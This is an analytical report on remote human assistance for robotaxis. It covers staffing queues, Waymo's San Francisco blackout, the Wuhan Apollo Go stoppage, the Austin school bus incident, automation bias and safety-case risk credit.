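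With b = 1, a company whose R is 25 needs 30 people, 20% more than its average load. A company whose R is 2,500 needs 2,550, only 2% more. The larger pool also answers faster. In the textbook version of the model, a little over a fifth of requests have to wait in either pool. If each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the average wait for those requests is 6 seconds in the small pool and 0.6 seconds in the large one. A growing company can therefore give each agent more cars without making any car wait longer on a normal day, even if its software doesn't improve.

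But the rule assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another. Suppose shared causes also push the whole fleet's demand up or down by a typical fraction c. The standard deviation becomes √(R + c²R²), and for a big fleet the second term is much larger than the first. If c is 10%, the standard deviation is about 6 people for the small pool and 255 for the large one. To keep the same margin, the small company needs one more person than the simple rule gives, and the large one needs about 205 more.

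| | R = 25 | R = 2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff under the simple rule, b = 1 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Spare staff | 20% | 2% |
| If requests rise by 10% | Still enough people | 200 people short |
| Wait for a new request after ten minutes of doubled demand | About 7 minutes | Nearly 10 minutes |

The large pool does much worse when demand rises moderately. When demand doubles, neither pool can keep up, and the wait keeps growing until the surge ends or someone reduces the demand.

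Pooling agents across cities gives some protection against local surges in requests. In an example with 20 equal cities that together keep 2,500 agents busy, a blackout doubles requests in one city. If each city had its own pool, cars there would face a wait of more than eight minutes once the blackout had lasted ten minutes. If one pool served all 20 cities, the wait would be about 18 seconds, because total requests would rise by only 5%. Expanding into new cities therefore makes a company less exposed to a power cut in any one of them, but it doesn't protect against a bad software update or a failure of the company's own servers, which can affect every city at once.

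### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo reported in its January 2026 filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that some traffic lights had gone dark by noon, and that its cars had no notable difficulty with them for the first few hours. At about 3 pm, Waymo began calling cars back to the depot because its facilities had lost power too.

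A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a request for an agent to confirm that it should go. At about 5 pm, these requests rose well above normal and agents took longer than usual to reply. Some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back. Service resumed the next day, except in areas that still had no power.

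Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a stoppage event. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, someone had to move the car. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that a Waymo spokesman counted 62 retrievals by the company's roadside staff or tow trucks and two cases in which first responders moved a car.

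Some accounts of the day report the number of long stops as the number of cars. KQED refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, and the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) refers to over 1,500 stalled ones. Fewer than 900 cars were in the area, so they averaged nearly two long stops each, though some may have had none.

The stops did not all happen at dark traffic lights. Waymo points out that the count includes stops caused by other drivers' erratic behaviour, general congestion and ordinary hold-ups such as a crowded merge. But the cars certainly stopped more often than usual. At the rate Hubbard reported for California in the third quarter of 2026, about one stop every 200 miles, the 829 cars would have needed to drive about 390 miles each to make 1,593 stops. Even a car that averaged 15 mph for all 11 hours would have covered only 165 miles. The real increase was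 probably much larger than this suggests, because Hubbard's figures probably include stops of 30 seconds or more, while the blackout count includes only those of at least two minutes.

Waymo's telephone line for first responders was overloaded at the same time. KQED reports that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold. Since July 2026, California law has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds. Waymo told a hearing of the city's Board of Supervisors in March that the surge in requests for remote assistance had also delayed answers on the first-responder line. A fire crew blocked by a robotaxi therefore could not count on reaching someone who might move it. Patrick Rabbitt, a deputy chief of the fire department, told the hearing that even when firefighters reach the company, its remote staff sometimes cannot move the car.

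The delays also affected people who weren't using Waymo. According to the SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on the way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout. A stopped car is usually only a nuisance, but when hundreds of driverless cars are on the road during a blackout, some are likely to stop where an emergency vehicle needs to pass.

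### Were there too few agents?

By a rough calculation, the backlog looks like a simple shortage of people. The calculation uses the roughly 70 agents Waymo had on duty in February 2026, and its other inputs are assumptions. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can give 140 answers a minute. If 829 cars each meet a dark traffic light every two minutes and a third of them ask for confirmation, they send about 138 requests a minute. Those requests would keep 69 agents busy on average, and Waymo would need about 77 under the square-root rule with b = 1. Its 70 agents would therefore have been too few even without requests from other cities.

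The match is doubtful, however, because the assumed demand conflicts with a number Waymo has published. At that pace, cars would have crossed nearly 25,000 dark lights in an hour. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, gives a total of a little over 7,000 for the whole day. Even if all of those crossings had happened in the 55 minutes between the start of the surge and the suspension of service, the cars would have crossed about 127 dark lights a minute. If a third of them had asked for help, agents would have received 42 requests a minute, less than a third of what 70 people could answer at 30 seconds each.

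Since the agents did fall behind, at least one of the other assumptions must also be wrong. Perhaps far fewer than 70 people were available, since the same staff serve every city and not all of them can take every request. The cars may have sent more than one request at the same junction, or requests about other things, such as how to get round a jam. Or answers may have taken much longer than 30 seconds. At 42 requests a minute, 70 agents would fall behind if answers took more than about 100 seconds on average.

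Slow answers are quite plausible in a blackout. Waymo describes junctions so congested that police had to direct traffic. A remote agent viewing such a junction through a car's cameras would have had to work out whose turn it was, and perhaps what an officer's gestures meant. Waiting cars also made the congestion worse, which could have led to more requests and made each one harder to answer.

Which remedy would work depends on what caused the backlog. If too few agents were on duty, adding people would fix it. But if each answer took three times as long as usual, a staffing plan based on everyday answer times would fail again, even with a generous margin. Outsiders can't tell which happened because Waymo hasn't published how many requests the cars sent that evening or how long agents spent on each one. At the hearing, its representatives also declined to say how long the disabled cars had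 obstructed traffic.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo's first fix was an alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, so that the company can act sooner. This could help a lot, because the backlog grows for as long as requests arrive faster than agents can answer them. If requests arrive at twice the rate staff can handle, the wait for a new request grows by a minute every minute. It would be ten minutes after ten minutes and 55 minutes after 55, or less if some cars stopped waiting. The alert strengthens human backup across the fleet by giving people an earlier chance to stop the service. But cars still have to get off the road after a suspension, and they may meet more dead lights on the way.

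Sam Cooper, who manages Waymo's incident response programme, told the hearing that the company could also now staff major incidents better, but he could not say how many people it had added. His colleague Chinmay Jain said that Waymo analyses demand in detail and can add agents to match. That works well when demand is predictable, as on a Friday evening or during a big concert. But a substation fire is unpredictable, so the extra agents would have to be on duty already or able to start within minutes, and paying people to stand by is expensive. Myrna Melgar, who chaired the hearing, told KQED afterwards that Waymo's support was adequate for day-to-day operations but not for disasters.

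The most important fix is that Waymo can now tell its cars when their region has a blackout, so they send fewer requests about dead traffic lights. Waymo expects this information to let the cars cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in the early days of the service, and wrote that it was refining them to match its current scale.

Of the five conditions for remote help to prevent harm, Waymo has deliberately made one less likely to be met, that the robot asks for help. This weakens the fallback if we measure it only by how many decisions a human reviews. But there is a strong argument that the change makes the streets safer. The cars could already handle dark traffic lights, and they crossed thousands of them that day. The confirmation check itself caused harm by leaving cars standing in junctions. And without hundreds of routine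 confirmations to handle, agents can get sooner to a car that is blocking an ambulance.

The argument for keeping the check is that the requests served a purpose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a blackout produces 2,000 requests about dark traffic lights, and in one case out of 1,000 the car is about to go when it should not. If agents catch every such mistake, dropping the check allows two bad crossings, either of which could injure someone. The real effect depends on how often agents told a car not to go, which Waymo has not disclosed. If they almost never did, the company lost little by dropping the check.

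The best policy probably depends on the length of the queue. When agents reply in seconds, asking for confirmation adds almost no delay, so it is reasonable to keep doing it. When replies take several minutes, a car waiting in a junction can be more dangerous than one that proceeds carefully. Marking a blackout region roughly fits this approach because it cuts requests only where many traffic lights are out.

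If cars send fewer requests to remote staff during a blackout, they lose a human check when the streets are most confusing. A police officer may be directing traffic at a junction where the lights are out. Until Waymo fixed the hand-signal fault behind one of its November 2026 recalls, a car that crossed these junctions with fewer requests for help might have misread the officer's signals.

Marking a region also means that one mistake can affect many cars. An agent who wrongly confirms a crossing endangers the people around one car, but if a person or program draws the boundary of a blackout wrongly, every car inside gets the wrong context. The cars can still see whether a particular light is working, which should limit the damage, but whoever controls the boundary needs more careful procedures than an agent who answers single requests.

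San Francisco's emergency management and fire departments also wanted Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices, so that its cars would stay out of emergency zones. That would prevent many requests, but Cooper could not commit to it at the hearing.

The first of two later disruptions in the Bay Area came on 4 July 2026, when traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo's cars, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed. Remote agents could not recharge them, so the useful human decision would have been to keep most of the cars away from the display.

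Waymo did make such a decision before a storm on 18 November. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that the company tracked the storm, reduced its fleet in advance and paused the service around 11 am. Two cars still got into trouble on the streets, and one of them blocked a flooded junction. That was a much better result than in the blackout, but a storm can be forecast, unlike a substation fire. Neither event was a power cut, so neither tested the blackout marking.

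### The Wuhan stoppage

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan began receiving reports that driverless taxis were blocking the roads (Caixin Global, *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads*, 2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. In a video cited by GDN Online, a traffic police officer said there were at least 100. Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the stopped cars (Wang, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026).

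The next morning the police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding, and that is still the only official cause. On 2 April an official at the city's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. Five months later Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), and no official finding appears to have come out since.

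The cars most likely lost contact with Baidu's servers. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that a communication failure was more likely than a fault in the driving software because so many cars stopped at once. Passengers also received messages citing a network problem. Analysts cited by TechNode (2026) suspected either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms, and thought the fault had triggered the cars' "safe stop" function.

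Passengers had very different experiences when they called for help:

- Lu Guanggu was on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road when his car stopped. He told Wang that customer service did not answer his repeated calls, and that an automated message about a "network issue" came after about half an hour. The car left the main carriageway only after the in-car SOS system responded, and a 20-minute trip took nearly two hours.
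- Another passenger pressed the SOS button after waiting ten minutes for staff whom the screen had promised in five. A person answered within seconds, offered a refund and said the passenger could get out, as FintecDaily recounts.
- The system cut off a third passenger's SOS calls several times. This passenger rang the company's hotline more than 20 times before anyone picked up, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), and the rescue staff were slow to arrive.
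- A passenger named Zhou got out with the help of passing traffic police, and Apollo Go still charged her the full fare, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*.

The same article quotes a customer service worker who knew nothing of a widespread fault and asked for a vehicle number. This is a serious gap in a mass failure, because staff who treat each call as a separate incident cannot tell callers what is happening or decide whom to rescue first. The doors did open, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic. A quick answer from a worker who knows the situation can help keep a passenger on an elevated ring road safe, even if the worker cannot control the car.

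If the Wuhan cars did stop because they lost contact, the failure there was different from the one in San Francisco. In San Francisco, the cars' requests got through, but people did not answer them in time. In Wuhan, the connection itself would have failed, so even many more remote assistants could not have moved the cars. More telephone staff would still have helped the passengers, provided the phone lines did not depend on the same servers. Waymo's remedy of having cars send fewer requests would not have been enough either, because a car can stop when it loses its connection even if it had no reason to send a request.

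When a fleet loses contact with its remote operators, only what each car can do alone can protect it. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over to the roadside. Stopping in the lane may be tolerable for one car, but 100 cars stopped on main roads can block a city, and the analysts in TechNode doubted that the safe-stop design had allowed for this. According to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026), a Chinese national standard that reached its final draft in June 2026 would require driving systems to handle a lost link or failed remote assistance by themselves, for example with a safe stop. The cars in Wuhan apparently did stop by themselves, so whether the standard would have prevented the jam depends on whether it counts a stop in a live lane as safe.

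Apollo Go suspended rides throughout Wuhan the next day, and China paused new permits for such vehicles. In August passengers could again book cars in three of Wuhan's outlying districts. By late November the company was running road tests in one of them to prepare for a phased return to commercial service, according to 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026).

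## Do remote staff check what a robot proposes, or simply approve it?

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth car drove past. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and one more car followed. There was no crash. This account comes from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

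The agent gave a wrong answer, and the car's software acted on it. If the agent had said "Yes", the car would presumably have waited. If the software had kept the car still for as long as its own sensors detected a stop arm, the wrong answer would have done no harm.

The investigators have not yet explained either failure. The agent may have had a poor view, or may have taken the passing cars as a sign that the bus was not loading. The question's wording may also have contributed, because it covered both whether this was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who doubted either one could have answered "No".

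The software failure differs from the one behind Waymo's school bus recall of December 2025. In those cases, according to NHTSA's recall report, the software classified the car as possibly blocking the bus and moved it out of the way. That could happen without an error by a remote agent. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November, eight weeks before the January incident.

In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations will not be binding. He also writes that Waymo refused the Austin school district's request not to operate during school bus hours. The NTSB has since begun investigating another incident, in which a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Claims Journal's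 *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query in November into whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations it knew of came after the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that Waymo says it has had no citations since March, and that a query is not a finding. NHTSA is also asking what caused the later incidents. If wrong answers from agents caused some of them, an update to how the car yields to buses would not have prevented them.

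### Questions and proposals

How much checking an agent does probably depends on what the car asks. An open question, such as which lane is closed, forces the agent to look at the scene because it doesn't suggest an answer. The agent can guess the answer to a yes-or-no question, and the wording may hint at the expected reply. When the car proposes a manoeuvre and asks for approval, the agent can accept it without checking.

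May Mobility's letter to Markey describes its agents as "suggesting or approving driving choices proposed by the vehicle" that may take it outside its pre-approved behaviour. This approval matters a great deal because it can let the car do something its normal limits would rule out. Motional's agents also approve proposed plans.

How a company judges its agents could also affect how carefully they check a robot's proposals. Motional measures its agents partly on how long they take to connect and resolve a request. May Mobility's managers watch agents during their shifts to assess accuracy and decision-making. Measuring speed is reasonable when a car is blocking a lane, but an agent who studies a doubtful plan for another 20 seconds will score worse on speed.

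More open forms of guidance are practical, at least in a simulator. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) had 23 people guide automated vehicles past roadworks in three ways (path planning, trajectory guidance and waypoint guidance), with up to four requests at once. Participants clearly preferred path planning, but we can't infer from that preference how many bad plans they would catch with it.

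The Austin agent answered a yes-or-no question, and the NTSB's account doesn't mention any manoeuvre for the agent to approve. The car had stopped, and the agent's answer led it to proceed. So the incident is good evidence that remote staff can be wrong, but not that they approve whatever a car proposes.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, distinguishes two kinds of error that this bias can produce. A commission error is following a wrong suggestion, as when an agent approves a path into a closed lane. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an agent overlooks a road worker whom the car has not detected.

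The experiments closest to remote vehicle work used students. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, asked 142 students to choose which of two uncrewed vehicles should carry out a mission, given each vehicle's travel time, its fuel use and how easily others could spot it. Each student did 60 missions with a recommendation from the software and 60 without. The recommendations were right 82.5% of the time.

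Students chose correctly on 85% of missions without a recommendation and 89% with one, and were slightly faster with one. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 82.5%, so the students were clearly checking some of them. Even if they accepted every good recommendation, they must have rejected more than a third of the bad ones to reach 89%. The recommendations had a small but real drawback. Students who also had to judge whether the system's information was accurate were right 94% of the time without recommendations and 93% with them.

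Explaining suggestions may not help people reject bad ones. In the first experiment in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), 73 students did a similar task with software that was right 80% of the time. When the display showed how the software had reached its recommendation, students accepted more of the good advice (92%, up from 88%) and became more inclined to agree in general, but they did not get better at rejecting bad advice. They were no more accurate on missions labelled high-risk, although mistakes there cost them more of their bonus. When they could choose whether to see the explanation, they viewed it on only 39% of missions. However, the team's results across all its studies suggest that explanations do improve accuracy overall.

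The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a much larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

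The problem may be less severe among people doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Where experts did show bias on realistic tasks, the evidence for it was much weaker. Remote agents are trained and are doing their real job, so they may well check more carefully than students or online workers.

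However, remote agents probably see bad suggestions far less often than the people in these experiments did. The suggestions were wrong 17.5% of the time in one of the student experiments, 20% in the other, and 30% in the main part of the mammogram experiment. If an agent reviewed 100 suggestions a shift and one in 10,000 was bad, the agent would see a bad one about once every 100 shifts, or five months of full-time work. None of these experiments tested whether people keep checking when errors are that rare, which would be hard to do in a session of two or three hours.

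### Why an approval rate proves little

Suppose a fleet sends 10,000 proposals and 1% of them are bad. An operator catches 80% of the bad ones and wrongly rejects 2% of the good ones. The operator therefore rejects 80 bad proposals and 198 good ones, and approves the other 9,722 (97.2%), including 20 bad ones.

The table compares this operator with three others who receive the same 10,000 proposals.

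| Operator | Bad proposals stopped | Good proposals blocked | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly rejects 2% | 80 | 198 | 97.2% |
| Rejects the same number at random | About 3 | About 275 | 97.2% |
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100 | 0 | 99% |

The first two operators have the same approval rate, but one stops most of the bad proposals and the other stops almost none. The perfect operator approves more than the good one, because most of the proposals the good one rejects are sound. A high approval rate therefore doesn't show whether an operator is checking carefully. Even if the companies had told Markey what share of remote sessions changed the vehicle's plan, he could not have worked out how well their staff were checking.

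The approval rate becomes even less informative as the software improves. If only one proposal in 10,000 is bad, the same operator blocks about 200 good ones and has an 80% chance of catching the bad one, which works out to about 250 good proposals blocked for each bad one stopped. A perfect operator would approve 99.99% of proposals, almost the same rate as someone who approves everything.

Whether it is worth wrongly blocking 250 proposals to stop one bad one depends on what the bad one would do. If each wrongly blocked proposal causes a one-minute delay, the delays add up to a little over four hours for each bad proposal stopped. That is a short delay for preventing a serious injury but a long one for avoiding a wrong turn. The delays can also create danger if the cars are waiting in traffic.

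Given the same numbers, a conscientious operator could gradually start approving nearly everything. When one proposal in 10,000 is bad, more than 99% of this operator's rejections are wrong. If colleagues or software keep flagging these mistakes, the operator will sensibly become more reluctant to reject proposals.

We can estimate the effect with signal detection theory, which Tatasciore and colleagues used in their analysis. It measures a person's ability to tell good proposals from bad ones separately from their readiness to reject proposals. Under its standard model, an operator who wrongly rejects 2% of good proposals and catches 80% of bad ones would catch only 42% if, with no loss of skill or attention, they became reluctant enough to wrongly reject only 0.1% of good ones. The number of good proposals blocked for each bad one stopped would fall from 250 to about 24.

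Reviewing past sessions at random doesn't measure this much better. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and May Mobility searches its records for sessions that its agents could have handled better. If a company reviewed 100 random sessions a week and one in 10,000 contained a bad proposal, it would find one about every two years. Starting with sessions that preceded hard braking, a complaint or a police report would work better, as long as the company also looks for bad approvals that caused no trouble.

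### Ways to make the check real

A company could measure checking directly by planting test cases. It would put recorded scenes with known bad proposals into an agent's normal queue and keep the agent's answers from reaching a car. If an agent stopped 40 out of 50, the company could be fairly confident that the true catch rate for such cases was between about 67% and 89%. If one real proposal in 10,000 were bad, it would take half a million real proposals to learn as much. The tests would also make bad proposals more common, which might keep agents more alert, but none of the experiments above tested that. Agents may learn to recognise the planted scenes, and the company can plant only the kinds of mistake it has thought of. The company would also need to stop planting scenes during a surge in requests.

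Neutral wording is easy to adopt, but the evidence for it is mixed. Waymo could have split its Austin question in two, or asked what signals the vehicle ahead was showing. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, students who got no recommendation were slightly better at spotting faulty information, but their final choices were four percentage points less accurate. Removing every hint could therefore do more harm than good. Warning staff that the software makes mistakes may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classifying tissue samples were less likely to adopt the AI's errors as their own if they had been warned. But Tatasciore and colleagues told their students that the software was imperfect, and the students still leaned towards agreeing with it.

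A second reviewer would catch more bad proposals, but the benefit shrinks when both reviewers make the same mistakes, as they often will when looking at the same blurred picture. If two people each catch 80% of bad proposals independently, and either can reject one, together they catch 96%. They also block nearly 4% of the good ones, or about 392 of 9,900. If nobody could spot the problem in 10% of bad proposals, two reviewers who each catch 80% overall, and judge the rest independently, would together catch only 89%. None of the experiments here tested a second reviewer, and using one for every request would roughly double the work. A second reviewer makes more sense for a few dangerous decisions, such as telling a car that has stopped for a possible school bus that it may go.

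More direct evidence supports showing raw video before the robot's proposal. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* asked people to judge whether defendants were guilty, with help from a supposed AI system that made mistakes; 150 people took part in its first experiment. The wrong advice misled people more when they saw it before making their own judgement than when they saw it afterwards. A control room could have an agent mark the open lanes on plain video before showing the car's planned path. If the two disagreed, the agent would have a reason to look again. However, the participants were members of the public judging written cases, so the benefit for trained staff watching traffic is uncertain. The extra step would also add several seconds to each answer.

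Giving people the final decision doesn't ensure that they check a recommendation well. In *Putting a human in the loop*, participants were more willing to use an algorithm, and more confident in the result, when they could adjust its recommendation, but their adjustments made the decisions less accurate. They also followed algorithms' advice more closely than almost identical advice from people.

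Of the five remedies, only letting the robot keep its cautious default does not depend on making people more attentive. Under this rule, a single answer from an agent would not be enough to move a car out of a safe state while its own sensors still indicated danger. The companies say their cars already reject unsafe advice, but the Austin car acted on a wrong answer. This may be because a "No" describes the scene, so the software can't check it for obstacles as it would a suggested path.

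A worked example shows how little one answer should count. Suppose a car's software puts the chance that it is facing a school bus with active signals at 90%. When the signals are active, agents wrongly say "No" 5% of the time. When they are not, agents correctly say "No" 98% of the time. After a "No", Bayes' rule gives:

P(signals active | "No") = (0.90 × 0.05) ÷ (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.98) ≈ 31%

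After an agent who is right at least 95% of the time answers "No", there is still nearly a one-in-three chance that children are boarding. For that chance to fall below one in 1,000, the software would have to be about 98% sure before asking that there were no active signals. These inputs are invented, and Waymo has not published how confident its car was in Austin. But the calculation suggests that the software should combine an agent's answer with its own estimate instead of discarding the estimate.

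No experiment here has tested this remedy on the road, and how much harm waiting does depends on where the car is. A car stopped for a school bus loses perhaps a minute, and the uncertainty ends when the bus drives away. A car waiting for confirmation at a dark traffic light, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco blackout, may itself be a hazard. The company therefore has to decide for each kind of scene whether waiting is the cautious choice.

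## How much credit should a safety case give a remote operator?

Risk credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case attributes to one protective measure. A remote operator can justify some credit, but a company that claims too much may put cars on the road that rely on help they won't get.

### How a protective measure earns credit

Engineers start with how often a dangerous situation arises. They then multiply by each measure's probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when the situation calls for it. The credit is the inverse of that probability:

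risk reduction factor = 1 ÷ probability of failure on demand

Suppose a fleet's cars would cause ten crashes a year by stopping in bad places if nobody were in the control room. If remote staff fail to prevent one in five of those crashes, two remain. The staff have cut crashes by a factor of five, so their credit is five.

Multiplying the failure rates of several measures only works if the measures fail independently. Suppose a car's software mishandles one hazard in 100 and remote staff fail to deal with one in five. Multiplying these rates gives one unhandled hazard in 500. But if the software mishandles hazards because it doesn't recognise them, the car probably won't ask for help either, and the true figure is close to one in 100.

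Process safety, the discipline developed for chemical plants and refineries, has a rule against this mistake. If the failure of a control loop caused the incident, Purdue University advises engineers not to count equipment from that loop as protection, and not to credit the operator more than once. For example, during the blackout, Waymo's surge in confirmation requests also delayed answers on its line for first responders. A safety case that credited remote confirmation and the first-responder line separately would have relied on both in an emergency that slowed them.

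A measure also needs evidence that it works. The Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors* requires each protection layer to be fast and strong enough for its job, and requires companies to maintain it, prove its failure rate and audit it periodically. (LOPA is layer of protection analysis, the process industry's method for adding up such credits.) If 29 independent trials in a row succeed, a company can be 95% confident that a measure fails less than one time in ten. Showing that it fails less than one time in 100 takes about 300 trials. But the trials have to resemble the real emergency, and requests from the same power cut aren't independent because they share a queue. A thousand of them may therefore provide little more evidence than a single trial of how the control room copes with a power cut.

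### The tenfold rule for alarms

The closest established parallel to a remote assistant is a plant operator responding to an alarm. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says the typical assumption is a 0.1 chance that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action. To claim a lower figure, a company has to take exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keep reviewing them.

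A failure probability of 0.1 gives a credit of ten, which British guidance treats as a boundary. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* classes an alarm function as "low integrity" if it reduces risk by a factor of up to ten. Above ten, the whole function, from the sensor through the operator to the equipment the operator uses, counts as a safety instrumented system and falls under BS EN 61511, the British edition of the international standard IEC 61511. That standard allows an operator to be part of such a system, so a company can claim a credit above ten for a function that includes a person, but it must justify the claim much more rigorously.

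Specialists doubt that operators always deserve even a credit of ten. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, questions whether companies do enough to ensure a 90% chance of success. Achieving that chance requires a working instrument, an unsuppressed alarm and an operator who knows what to do. The Process Improvement Institute says some companies give human responses no credit, partly because error rates are so hard to measure. According to *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)*, nuisance alarms and alarm floods also affect how dependably operators respond.

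A remote assistant's job is harder in some ways than a plant operator's. The plant operator works with one familiar installation, while the assistant sees a new street through cameras and often has only seconds to understand it. But assistants answer requests all day, so they get more practice, and their employers can collect far more data on how they perform.

### The five conditions in numbers

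The probability that remote help prevents harm is the probability that all five conditions hold, and one minus that is remote help's probability of failure on demand. All the values in this table are illustrative.

| Condition | Ordinary day | Surge in requests |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| The link works | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The answer comes in time | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| The answer is right | 0.97 | 0.97 |
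| The robot acts on it | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| **All five happen** | **81%** | **26%** |
| **Risk reduction** | **About 5 times** | **About 1.3 times** |

Every value in the ordinary column is at least 90%, yet the credit for this control room is only about five, half of the process industry's ten. Purdue University's rules require a protection layer to cut risk at least tenfold, so an engineer who followed them strictly would not count the control room as one.

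The weakest condition limits the credit. If the robot asks for help in only 90% of dangerous situations, the credit can't exceed a tenfold reduction, even with a perfect link and perfect staff. Hiring enough people to halve the share of late answers would raise the credit from 5.3 to 6. Improving the software instead, so that the robot asks 99% of the time, would raise it from 5.3 to 9.4.

The surge column accounts only for changes in the speed of answers. In a real power cut, the link may also be worse and the scenes harder to judge, so 1.3 could be too generous.

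A company should combine the two columns by weighting each by its share of dangerous requests, not its share of hours. Suppose surges take up 1% of the year but produce 20% of the dangerous requests. The combined credit is then 3.4, compared with 5.2 if the company weights by hours.

### What standards and companies count on

UL 4600, the *Standard for Safety Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (UL, 2023), is the standard written specifically for the safety cases of driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that drive without human supervision and allows no credit for a human's contribution to the driving task, including a teleoperator's. It also covers how the vehicle responds to remote commands.

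How much credit to give a remote assistant's advice is less clear, because the industry does not define it as driving. UL 4600 requires a company to identify what people in non-driving roles contribute to safety, but does not cover how to ensure that they make that contribution. It allows credit for training or qualifications only as far as these provide objective evidence of ability. A company can therefore follow the standard and still have to work out for itself how reliable its remote staff are.

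*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains that UL 4600 also lets the creator of a safety case decide what "safe" means, though the standard strongly recommends adding up the total risk instead of judging each risk alone. This matters for remote help, which can reduce one risk while adding another.

Industry guidance makes the vehicle responsible for its own safety. In *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case*, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, or AVSC (2023), describes a driving system that brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition when circumstances exceed its abilities. Remote assistance complements the vehicle and improves "overall system performance and utilization". The British standards body BSI (2023) goes further and excludes "any immediate safety critical interventions" from its definition of remote assistance, though it lists safety among the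 things remote assistance supports.

The French Ministry for Transportation's *Automated road transport safety demonstration* (2024) sensibly states that the safety demonstration must cover remote intervention if the system relies on it to operate safely. It also cites European rules under which the test scenarios should include an absent operator and the assessment must cover an operator's mistakes.

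Aurora has published an unusual amount about its safety case. Its public framework starts from the claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe on public roads, and supports it with claims about normal driving, faults, continuous improvement, misuse and unavoidable events, and the company itself. According to its *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025), Aurora builds a separate case for each use. For example, while drivers were on board, the case included claims about how Aurora hired and trained them. The driverless case drops those claims, so something else has to provide the protection the drivers gave.

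### Can Aurora and Waymo both be right?

Aurora requires its trucks to stay safe when no remote specialist responds. If they meet that requirement, their safety case should give remote answers no credit for preventing crashes. Waymo, by contrast, counts requests for remote help from cars that could confidently proceed as "a helpful safety redundancy".

Both can be right, because a measure can reduce risk without the safety case relying on it. If a fleet is acceptably safe even when no remote operator responds, the crashes its operators prevent add to its safety margin. The company would need to prove the size of that addition only if it counted it toward its safety target.

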